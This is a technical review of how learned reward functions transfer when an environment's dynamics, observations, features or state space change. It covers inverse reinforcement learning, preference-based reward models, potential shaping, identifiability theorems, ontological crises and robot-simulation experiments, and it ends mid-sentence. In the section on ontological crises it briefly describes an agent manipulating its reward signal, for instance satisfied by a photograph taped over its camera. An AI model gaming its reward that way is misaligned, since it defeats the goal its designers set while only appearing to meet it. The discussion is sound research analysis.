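# Transferring learned rewards and goals across changed state representations

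## Rewards, goals and the ways a state description can change

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, computed by a rule that expresses the designer's goal. A person may write the rule or a program may learn it, but either way it depends on a description of the state, such as positions on a map, pixels in an image or items in a list. Reward transfer means using a rule from one setting in another, where the world behaves differently or the state is described differently. In the new setting, the rule may still reward the outcomes its designer wanted, or it may reward others or produce no number at all. Work on the problem comes from robotics, the training of language models, and a more speculative literature on agents that revise their whole model of the world.

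### A delivery robot on a grid

A robot carries parcels on one floor of an office building, laid out as a grid of five by five cells. The mail room is in the south-west corner, the office that ordered the parcel is in the north-east corner, and the middle cell has a carpet that the robot's wheels damage. A *state* is a full description of everything in the situation that matters to the task. Here, that means the robot's cell and whether the parcel is on board, which makes 25 × 2 = 50 states. A *state representation* is the set of variables used to describe the states, in this case row, column and parcel. The robot has four *actions*, one step north, south, east or west, and it hands over the parcel when it enters the office. The *dynamics* are the rule for which state follows from a given state and action. Here, the robot moves one cell in the chosen direction, or stays put if a wall is in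 the way. Dynamics can also involve chance, for instance if the wheels slip one time in ten.

The robot may not have direct access to the state. Instead, it gets an *observation*, such as a picture from a ceiling camera, and has to work out where it is from that. *Features* are quantities that someone computes from the state because they are relevant to the goal, such as whether the wheels are on carpet.

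A *reward function* gives a number to a state, or to a state, an action and the next state. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a weighted sum of features, and for the robot such a sum could be:

reward = 20 × (parcel delivered on this step) − 1 × (step taken) − 5 × (wheels on carpet)

Some goals depend on what happened earlier, and designers can write those as reward machines, which are small automata that read symbols true of each state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. One good policy sends the loaded robot north along the west wall and then east along the north wall. This route takes eight steps and crosses no carpet, for a total of 20 − 8 = 12. A route through the middle also takes eight steps but totals 7.

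### Learning the reward instead of writing it

Picking the numbers 20, 1 and 5 is easy for a toy problem, but choosing rewards for merging onto a motorway is hard. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers the reward function from an expert's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem and three algorithms. Many methods share a loop, which Arora and Doshi present as a template. The program guesses the weights, computes the best policy for them, compares that policy with the expert's behaviour, adjusts the weights, and repeats until the two agree closely enough. If a human courier always walks round the carpet, the loop should settle on weights that make walking round it the best choice. Researchers used this approach to recover a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the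 result to fly advanced manoeuvres. The courier's routes do not determine the size of the carpet penalty, since any penalty above zero fits them, and there are mathematical limits on how far demonstrations can narrow the answer.

Some behaviour is easy to recognise and hard to demonstrate. For such cases Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and say which they preferred. A neural network assigns a number to each moment in a clip, and the sum over the clip predicts the person's choice:

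P(first clip preferred) = exp(sum₁) / (exp(sum₁) + exp(sum₂))

A reward function learned from data is a *reward model*. Training adjusts the reward model's network until its predictions fit the recorded choices, while a second network learns a policy that collects the predicted reward. For reward sums of 3 and 1, the formula gives about an 88 per cent chance that the first option is chosen. Sums of 103 and 101 give the same result, and so, as the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, comparisons can only determine differences in reward. The reward network takes observations and actions as input, not states; for the Atari games it takes the last four observations. This matters a good deal for transfer, because a delivery robot with this kind of reward model would have a goal defined in terms of camera pixels.

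### Four changes

Suppose something changes after the robot has a reward function that works. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts such changes by splitting one step of interaction into five parts: the starting state, the observation given the state, the action, the next state given the state and action, and the reward. New dynamics and new observations both fit this scheme. But the scheme compares probabilities over the same states before and after the change, and it has no separate category for the features in which the reward is written. We therefore need to add two kinds of change, a new set of features and a new state space.

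**New dynamics.** Builders put up a partition between the fourth and fifth columns, with a gap only at the southern end. The old policy drives the robot along the north wall to the partition, where it keeps trying to go east indefinitely, losing a point each step. The reward function needs no change, because every state, action and next state it takes as input still exists. A planner that uses it finds a new route east along the south wall, through the gap and then north, again for a total of 12.

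**New observations of the same states.** The building manager replaces the ceiling camera with one that mirrors the picture east to west. The robot's 50 states and its moves stay the same. A reward function written in terms of rows, columns and parcels can still be computed if somebody fixes the step that works out the state from the picture. A reward model that takes the picture as input still returns a number, as a network does for any image of the right size. But on a bare floor the north-west corner now looks the way the north-east corner used to, so the model rewards a delivery to the wrong place. If the manager had instead installed a laser scanner with a different output format, the model could not run.

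Such a change can also be hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7. After the change, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera is mirrored, so the camera still shows "left" 70 per cent of the time. The agent can detect the change from its observations only when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

**A new set of features.** The old software marked each cell as carpet or bare floor. An update replaces that label with rolling resistance. The term "5 × (wheels on carpet)" can no longer be evaluated as written, though the floor and the robot have not changed. If carpet is the only surface with high resistance, an engineer can recover the old label with a threshold and compute the old reward exactly. If the floor also has a rubber mat that resists the wheels as much as carpet does, no formula over the new features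 can recover the label. Whether the old reward stays computable depends on whether the new features determine the old ones. Learned rewards have a related weakness even before the features change. Arora and Doshi note that in inverse reinforcement learning the features are prior knowledge, and that accuracy depends on features that both cover the facets of the expert's reward and distinguish between them.

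**A new state space.** The state space can change in several ways. The floor might gain a sixth column, which brings the count to 60 states. If the old reward function is a table with one entry per state, ten states have no entry. If it is a formula over features that make sense in the new column, it extends automatically, though not necessarily as the designer would like. Or the robot might switch to a coarser map that treats several cells as one, a *state abstraction*. If a step onto the carpet carried a penalty of 6 and a step onto the bare cell beside it a penalty of 1, and both cells now belong to one state, the old function assigns it two different penalties. In the hardest case, the new model consists of surfaces, masses and forces instead of cells, and nothing in it is labelled "parcel" or "on board". The old function is then undefined everywhere in the new space until someone supplies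 a *state correspondence*, a mapping that pairs new states with old ones.

The boundaries between these cases are blurry. Swapping a camera changes only the observations if the agent's goal refers to something in the world that the picture shows, but it changes the state space if the agent treats the picture itself as the state. Stuart Armstrong, interviewed in AXRP's episode 18 (2022), uses the term "model splintering" for when the features or concepts behind a reward function break down, and he places all such breakdowns on one continuum. At the mild end, whether a car in a new colour is still a car has one obvious answer. At the other end are changes of ontology, where it may be quite unclear what to do.

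### The claim that rewards transfer better than policies

Much of the interest in learning rewards comes from the view that rewards transfer better than policies. Arora and Doshi call the reward function "inherently more transferable" than the observed agent's policy, and credit the point to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

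The survey's reason is that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, will probably make a learned policy unusable, with no simple way to revise it, while the reward function is unaffected. The standard formula for the value of an action shows why one might expect this. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, R for the reward and γ for a factor that discounts the future. Then

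Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × (value of the best action in s′)]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. The dynamics T are inside Q, and so the policy has them baked in. R makes no reference to them. The robot's partition changed T, which ruined the policy and left R alone.

Some measurements show less damage than "unusable" suggests. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate results from the benchmark Robust Gymnasium for a policy that learned to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, without any noise. It scored 5,751. Random noise on its actions, which they count as a change in dynamics, cut the score to 3,790 at the lower of two noise levels and to 3,072 at the higher. The policy therefore lost between a third and a half of its score but still ran. Bigger changes did more harm. When testers moved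 policies from one robot arm to other models of arm, all seven learning methods lost roughly 75 to 84 per cent of their score, although the arms also looked different, so the change in dynamics may not explain the whole loss. These tests cover only the policy half of the comparison, because none of them transferred a reward function and trained a new policy on it.

The survey's claim about rewards is more qualified than the slogan. A learned reward can be used unchanged if the new agent has the same environment and goals as the old one. The journal version, Arora and Doshi's *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), also requires the same actions. If the two differ mildly, for example because the new agent's problem has extra states, the reward is still "a useful basis" and probably "simply needs to be extended" to those states. The argument therefore covers new dynamics and a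 slightly larger state space, but it does not address a camera that mirrors the picture or a feature that disappears from the software.

Transfer to new dynamics is also harder when the reward is learned. The formula for Q separates R from T, but a learned reward is inferred from behaviour, which depends on both. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a car that learns from drivers on a closed test track and then has to drive on city streets. The learner can be wrong about how the streets behave and about the reward it inferred from the track, whereas ordinary training with a known reward has mainly the first source of error. Transfer across dynamics is still the stated aim of the field, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pursue it by choosing which dynamics the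 expert should demonstrate in.

### When the old states are gone

The hardest case of a new state space is what Peter de Blanc (2011) calls an *ontological crisis*. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, he uses *ontology* to mean the model of the environment with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions, including the things and properties it takes the world to contain. He treats the agent's goal as a utility function, which plays the role of a reward function here and assigns a number to each possible state in the ontology. An agent that upgrades or replaces its ontology faces a crisis because its original goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology". De Blanc adds that the agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goals.

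Such an agent compares two actions by taking the states that might result from each, multiplying each state's probability by its utility, and adding up the results. The utility function assigns numbers to states in the old ontology, O₀, but the probabilities now come from the new model and so belong to states in the new ontology, O₁. Each term in the sum therefore has a probability but no utility. More data would not help, because the agent could know its exact state in O₁ and still have no utility for it.

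De Blanc describes an agent whose ontology is classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, its utility can no longer be calculated this way. Human physicists did carry temperature over into newer theories. Armstrong mentions its modern definition, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, but he also counts the neuroscience of feeling hot or cold as a direct successor to the old concept. The agent's utility function contains no instruction to look for a successor or to choose between these two.

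LessWrong's page *ontology identification* describes a similar case with a goal that seems more precise, making as much diamond as possible. A programmer who knows atomic but not nuclear physics has the agent represent each carbon atom as a token of type 6, with a list of the atoms bound to it. The programmer then writes a utility function that counts the type-6 tokens bound to exactly four others. Later the agent's model comes to consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If the old function still runs on the new representation, it finds no type-6 tokens and returns zero for every possible future, so the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The common-sense fix is to reinterpret "carbon" as "nucleus with six protons". That still leaves open whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, should count, and the page treats this as a question of value that the discovery of neutrons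 does not answer. The same failure can occur without new physics. The page predicts that an agent would much sooner find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which would have the same effect on the old function.

One way around this problem is to define the goal on the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the environment, and any signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. For the delivery robot, the goal "the camera shows the parcel in the office" would still be defined after any revision of physics, but a photograph taped over the lens would satisfy it. The approach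 also requires the sensors to stay the same, which de Blanc's models assume but which would not hold if the camera were changed.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines the goal in terms of the environment. The designer specifies the objects that matter, and the agent searches whatever model it learns for structures that match those specifications. If nothing matches, Hibbard writes, the agent fails or keeps searching.

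## Proofs about how far demonstrations fix a reward

Most of the mathematics on reward transfer deals with new dynamics, the mildest of the changes that the delivery robot went through. It starts from the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that explains the demonstrations equally well. A reward is *identifiable* if it is the only one in the feasible set, which almost never happens. The courier's routes fit any carpet penalty above zero, and on the original floor all of these penalties lead to the same routes. If builders made the way round two steps longer, a robot with a penalty of 5 would still go round, but a robot with a penalty of 1 would cross the carpet. The proofs establish how large the feasible set is and when the rewards in it start to produce different behaviour.

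### Potential shaping

One way to produce members of the feasible set is *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The number can be anything, except that states where the task ends get 0. Then change the reward from R to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The transformation adds a state's potential to the reward when the agent enters that state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Along a complete route these terms cancel except for the starting state's potential, which is the same for every route, so the routes keep their ranking. Andrew Ng and two colleagues introduced the transformation in 1999 and proved that it preserves the best policies, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) recount in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

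In a small example without discounting (γ = 1), "left" leads from state A to B and "right" leads from A to C. Leaving B ends the task with a reward of 0, and leaving C ends it with a reward of 1. B has a potential of 5, and every other state has a potential of 0.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| "left" from A to B | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| "right" from A to C | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
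| leaving B | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| leaving C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |

Going left totals 5 − 5 = 0 and going right totals 0 + 1 = 1, as before. An expert who always goes right fits both columns.

Now suppose the environment changes so that "left" leads to D, a state that already existed but that no action reached. Leaving D also gives a reward of 0. If the learner stored its reward by state and action, "left" from A still gives 5, but the agent no longer passes through B, so it never loses the 5 again. An agent trained on the shaped reward now goes left, because that gives it a return of 5 instead of 1, although the true return of going left is 0.

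The 1999 proof still holds, because it requires the potential of the state that the agent actually enters. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, say the failure occurs because this requirement is not met. A reward stored by state and action depends on the next state under the old dynamics, but the new dynamics lead to a different state. Storing the reward by state, action and next state would not be enough to fix this. The move from A to D never happened in the old environment, so the demonstrations don't constrain its reward.

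A new discount factor can cause a similar problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that data which cannot rule out potential shaping cannot guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, even a very similar one. The exception is an environment that never offers a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. In the original example, if B has a potential of 500 and the shaped reward is used with γ = 0.99, going left gives a reward of 500 immediately and −500 a step later. The second reward is discounted to −495, so going left is worth 5, while going right is worth 0.99. A large enough potential can reverse the choice in this way however close the two discount factors are.

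### Redistribution over next states

If the reward depends on the next state, there is a further ambiguity. An expert who plans ahead weighs each action by its average reward over the possible next states, so the demonstrations carry information only about that average. Skalse and colleagues use the name *S′-redistribution* for any change to the reward that keeps the average the same for every state and action:

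Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. One reward function gives 0 for either outcome, and another gives +10 for the first and −10 for the second. The average reward is 0 under both, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the odds then become 90 to 10, the action is still worth 0 under the first function but is worth 9 − 1 = 8 under the second. Transitions with zero probability don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything.

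Skalse and colleagues turn this into a theorem on transfer. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any target value for each state-action pair, there is a reward function that differs from the true one only by redistribution under the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics, the average of that same function equals the target wherever the next-state probabilities have changed. In the example, rewards of +125 and −125 would make the action worth 100 at odds of 90 to 10. The result covers any data source that can be computed from the expert's Q-values, including the behaviour of perfect experts and of the standard models of imperfect ones.

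This strong result depends on two choices in the set-up. First, rewards depend on the next state. If they depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and potential shaping is the main ambiguity left for the usual models of imperfect experts. Second, rewards can be any size. If the odds shift only from 50–50 to 51–49, the rewards must be +5,000 and −5,000 for the action to be worth 100. A learner that keeps its rewards between −10 and 10 could be wrong by at most 0.2 in this case.

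Comparisons between clips avoid part of the problem, because each clip shows which outcome occurred. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons fix the reward of every possible transition, provided that people's mistakes follow exactly the formula used by Christiano and colleagues and that the comparisons include single steps and an empty clip, which supplies a zero point. Rewards of +10 and −10 would then be easy to tell from 0 and 0. Even this idealised data would not constrain the rewards of impossible transitions, such as moving from A to D. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for a teacher who selects the feedback. Comparisons constrain the reward most overall, although demonstrations constrain it more per query when few queries are allowed. Even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves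 some ambiguity.

Skalse and colleagues also remark in passing that no guarantee is possible if the two environments have very different reachable states. In that case the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend a pattern one way rather than another. The remark applies directly to an agent whose new model contains states it has never visited.

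### What a second environment adds

The positive results assume an expert who does not always take the best action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, model the expert as maximising reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, known as entropy regularisation. Such an expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ sets the size of the bonus. An observer can therefore use the expert's choice frequencies to work out how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfect expert's choices show only which action is best.

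Even so, one expert is not enough. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that fits the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. Counting unknowns also shows that the expert's policy does not determine v. The delivery robot has 50 states and four actions, so there are 200 rewards to find. The four choice frequencies in each state must sum to one, so a complete record of the policy supplies only 150 independent numbers, which leaves 50 unknowns, one value of v for each state.

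The policy of a second expert, pursuing the same reward under different dynamics, gives a second expression for R, with its own unknown function v. Setting the two expressions equal for every state and action produces 200 equations in 100 unknowns. If the dynamics differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which doesn't affect the best policy because these problems have no final step. Observing experts with the same dynamics but different discount factors can also supply the missing information, even though a difference in discounting can ruin a transferred reward.

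Cao and colleagues define "enough" by a condition on functions that is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a calculation of a matrix's rank, the number of independent columns. The matrix is built by placing I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action a, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments, and stacking the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For the robot, the required rank would be 99. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35.

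Random dynamics are an easy case, though, because they differ everywhere. Rolland and colleagues also prove that the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of what the agent does. A courier who likes sunny days and one who does not care will take the same routes in every city, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their behaviour.

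This kind of ambiguity is often harmless, since a robot whose learned reward also favours sunshine still delivers the parcels correctly. A further theorem states that rewards learned from two environments transfer to a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would not narrow the set of feasible rewards. Rolland and colleagues check this in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates outside its control. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward would require a matrix of rank 799, but the rank is only 552. The transfer condition still holds for a third environment with much larger fluctuations. The same reward could cause problems if a new technology let the firm control its productivity, because the unresolved part of the reward would then affect the firm's decisions.

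The other remedy is to know more about the reward beforehand. In the same model, the true reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. If the learner is given these features, demonstrations from two experts determine the weights exactly.

### When two environments are nearly the same

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the experts' policies are known exactly. In practice, a learner sees a limited number of demonstrations and finds a reward for which the experts are close to optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses an example with two states and two actions to show how poorly such a reward can transfer. The expert values state 1 and is indifferent to state 0. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever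 the expert does, so the expert acts at random. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

The rank test passes for every β above zero. But if β is tiny, the second expert also acts almost at random, and the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts' behavior nearly perfectly. In a third environment, an agent in state 1 can stay or leave. If it is trained on this opposite reward, it tends to leave the state that the expert valued.

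Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use *principal angles* to measure how different two environments are. This is like locating a boat by taking bearings from two points on the shore. If the lines of sight cross at a wide angle, a small error in either bearing barely moves the estimate. If they are almost parallel, they still cross at one point, but a small error can move that point a long way.

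For rewards, the "lines" have more dimensions. A reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, which gives 200 axes for the delivery robot. Potential shaping under dynamics P can shift this point by any vector in a subspace U_P, which has 50 dimensions here. Demonstrations under P show which parallel copy of U_P contains the true reward, but not where in that copy it lies. Demonstrations under a second set of dynamics give a copy of another subspace, and the true reward must lie where the two copies meet.

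The principal angles between subspaces V and W come one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in V and any direction in W. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Formally,

cos θᵢ(V, W) = max ⟨v, w⟩

where v and w are vectors of length 1 from V and W, and where v is perpendicular to v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁ and w to w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, the vectors that gave the earlier angles. For two sets of dynamics, V and W are the shaping subspaces. The first angle, θ₁, is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank test passes, and its size carries the information that the test leaves out.

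The theorem for two experts bounds the loss from transfer. Suppose each expert falls at most ε̂ short of optimal under the learned reward. Then a policy trained on that reward, under any dynamics whatever, falls short of the best policy by at most

ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂/2)]

as judged by the true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of regularisation. With a second angle of 10 degrees, this bound is about 66 times as large as with a right angle.

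With one expert, the guarantee covers only dynamics near the original. Write P₀ for the expert's dynamics, θ_max for the largest principal angle between P₀ and the new dynamics P, and D for the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers. The loss is then at most

ε_P = (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max(P₀, P)}

The angle should be large between two training environments and small between the training environment and the new one. Small changes in the transition probabilities keep all the angles small, so this result proves that a reward learned from one expert degrades gradually as those probabilities change. It is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, by which any change in the probabilities can be ruinous, because the assumptions differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let rewards depend only on state and action, and they limit the size of the rewards,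 which is where D comes from.

The guarantees are also very loose. With the standard entropy bonus, the two-expert bound includes a factor of the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). For four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 4¹², or nearly 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bounds are for the worst case, and they leave open how far the bounds can be tightened. The theorems explain what makes transfer easier or harder, but the bounds would be little use for deciding whether a given robot is safe to deploy.

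### Limited data and leftover ambiguity

A learner can pick one reward from the feasible set by convention, instead of shrinking the set with more environments, and study how accurately the data determine that reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this with an *anchor*, an assumption that fixes the average immediate reward in each state under some reference behaviour. In its medical example, the reference is giving no treatment. The anchor removes the freedom that potential shaping leaves. If the anchor is wrong, more data will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the resulting error.

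Once the anchor is in place, the simplest procedure estimates the reward from the experts' demonstrations and then plans with it in the new environment. Any error in the estimated reward carries over into the planning. The paper's alternative solves both steps as one system of equations, which cancels the direct effect of that error to first order, but not the effect of errors in modeling how either environment behaves. The proven bound on the policy's loss shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data for both procedures, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many observations from both environments.

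The paper tests the two procedures on a simulated treatment of sepsis with 128 states and eight actions. With 2,500 expert episodes, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the estimated value of states from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting policy barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method estimated the values about as well, yet its error in the reward was more than three times that of the simple procedure. A more accurate reward apparently does not always bring more success in the new environment, at least for one chosen target. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for a different convention, choosing the member of the feasible set by least squares.

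Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to picking an arbitrary member and then treating it as the truth. They propose to choose whatever does best in the worst case over the whole feasible set:

choose x to minimise max L(r, x), with the maximum over all feasible rewards r

Here x is the decision, such as a policy for the new environment, and L(r, x) is its loss if r is the true reward. The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the demonstrations are for a particular use, and the same demonstrations can be ample for one use but useless for another.

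In Lazzati and Metelli's worked example, Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has six pieces of feedback from her and must estimate how strongly she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The feasible rewards give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. A conventional method would have returned a single number without showing this uncertainty. The algorithm they prove efficient only compares two given policies and does not yet plan in a new environment.

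### Shared states and known features

Most of these proofs assume that the expert is optimal or departs from optimality in a known way. This assumption is the easiest to relax. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can add an error term for experts who do worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several demonstrators, none of whom has to be close to optimal, but the method requires knowing how far from optimal each one is.

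The calculations depend much more heavily on the assumption of a shared state space. Cao and colleagues, Rolland and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Lazzati and Metelli all define the old and new environments on the same states and actions. Each row of Rolland and colleagues' matrix equates the reward of one state and action in the first environment with the reward of the same state and action in the second. If the robot's old map has cells and its new one has surfaces and masses, nobody can write any of these rows. Principal angles are likewise defined only between subspaces of the same space of rewards.

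A formula based on features, such as "5 × (wheels on carpet)", could apply to states that the expert never saw, but the proofs that use features take them as given. The three quantities in the investment model came from economists who already knew the form of the reward. Villin and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner can compute for every state and action, and that only the weights are unknown. The theorems therefore do not cover the software update that removed the carpet label, or a new state space that comes without a correspondence to the old states. Some robot-control experiments try to learn that correspondence from data.

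## Small-world experiments on rewards reused under new dynamics

The theorems give worst-case bounds for a transferred reward, and experiments measure how badly it does in particular cases. Most of these experiments follow the same procedure. A program learns a reward from demonstrations in one environment. The researchers then change the dynamics, discard the old policy, train a new agent on the learned reward, and score the agent with the true reward, which they hid from the program. The states and their description stay the same throughout.

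### Relearning in an altered environment

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on a method that alternates between training two networks, a policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator learns to classify each step as the expert's or the policy's, and the policy earns more reward for steps that look like the expert's. An older method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), works in much the same way, but only its policy is useful. Once that policy matches the expert, an ideal GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step, which is no use as a reward.

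Fu and colleagues get a usable reward by fixing the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The two h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping that arises in training. After training, the researchers keep only g. It depends only on the current state, so it cannot give an action a misleading bonus the way the shaped reward for "left" did in the earlier example. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour is correct up to a constant and therefore works under any dynamics.

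In random worlds with 16 states and four actions, the learned state-only reward g matched the true reward, and an agent trained on it behaved optimally after the dynamics changed. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the new agent did only slightly better than a random one. In a maze where the researchers moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other, only the state-only reward consistently led new agents to the goal. The rewards that used actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

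The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the learned reward found a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with −59 for a GAIL policy transferred unchanged, but this was less than half the 316 scored by an agent trained on the true reward.

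The restriction to states lowers performance when the goal depends on actions, as with a penalty for effort. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, with no change in the environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the version that used actions scored 1,840.

### Discriminators that fail on beginners

Luo and colleagues wanted to drop that restriction, and they found another reason why rewards from adversarial training transfer badly. The discriminator trains against a policy that keeps improving. By the end, it has been training mostly on near-expert behaviour for a long time, and it may no longer correctly classify the clumsy behaviour that a new agent starts with. The learned reward therefore depends on the policy trained alongside it as well as on the dynamics.

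To check this, they saved GAIL's discriminator every five rounds while it trained on HalfCheetah. They also trained an agent on the true reward and recorded its behaviour as it improved. The discriminators saved late in training gave higher rewards to the agent's poor early behaviour than to its good later behaviour. A new agent trained from scratch on such a reward would be pushed towards worse behaviour even if the dynamics stayed the same.

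DARL, a discriminator ensemble, averages the rewards from discriminators saved throughout training. It also compresses the state and action before passing them to the discriminator, and trains this compression to remove information that would help predict the next state, which makes it harder for the discriminator to build the old dynamics into the reward. The compression needs careful tuning. Without compression, agents learned in the original environment but not in the changed one, while too much compression removed information that the reward needed.

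Luo and colleagues tested DARL on four simulated robots under 20 randomly chosen strengths of gravity, from about half to nearly twice the Earth's. They counted how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a training update had improved the policy. DARL agreed with the true reward on 91 to 94 per cent of updates, and the state-only method of Fu and colleagues on 29 to 61 per cent. This measure is a little unfair to weak methods, because each reward is judged on the policies it produced, and when a policy never learns much, the differences to judge are small. But the final scores also favoured DARL. Agents trained with it came close to those trained on the true reward, while the other learned rewards failed to produce a working policy.

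When a reward fails to transfer in a robot simulation, the cause could be the ambiguity described by the theorems, a discriminator that inaccurately scores policies early in training, or a training run that went badly. In a world with a few dozen states, a computer can calculate the best policy for any reward directly, which rules out the last two causes.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

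The proofs show that a second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity, but demonstrations take time, so it matters which environments the expert works in. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the learner choose them. Their program keeps a set of rewards that could explain the demonstrations so far. It then picks the environment in which the best single policy for all those rewards would, on average, fall furthest short of optimal.

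In one maze, three squares are goals and some others are lava. An expert who always starts in the same place in the same maze walks to the nearest goal every time, so the demonstrations never reveal the other two. The program found all three goals by moving obstacles between rounds, within three rounds of two demonstrations each. Placing obstacles at random did not reveal all three in that time.

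Villin and colleagues replace this rule with one based on information and prove a guarantee for it. For each environment P, they calculate a matrix H_P that measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a change in any feature weight or combination of weights. When the response is large, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that weight or combination. No number of demonstrations in P will reveal a change that leaves the expert's behaviour the same, such as potential shaping or a change to rewards in places the expert cannot reach.

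Adding up these matrices for the environments used so far gives the accumulated information H. The information gain of an environment is then

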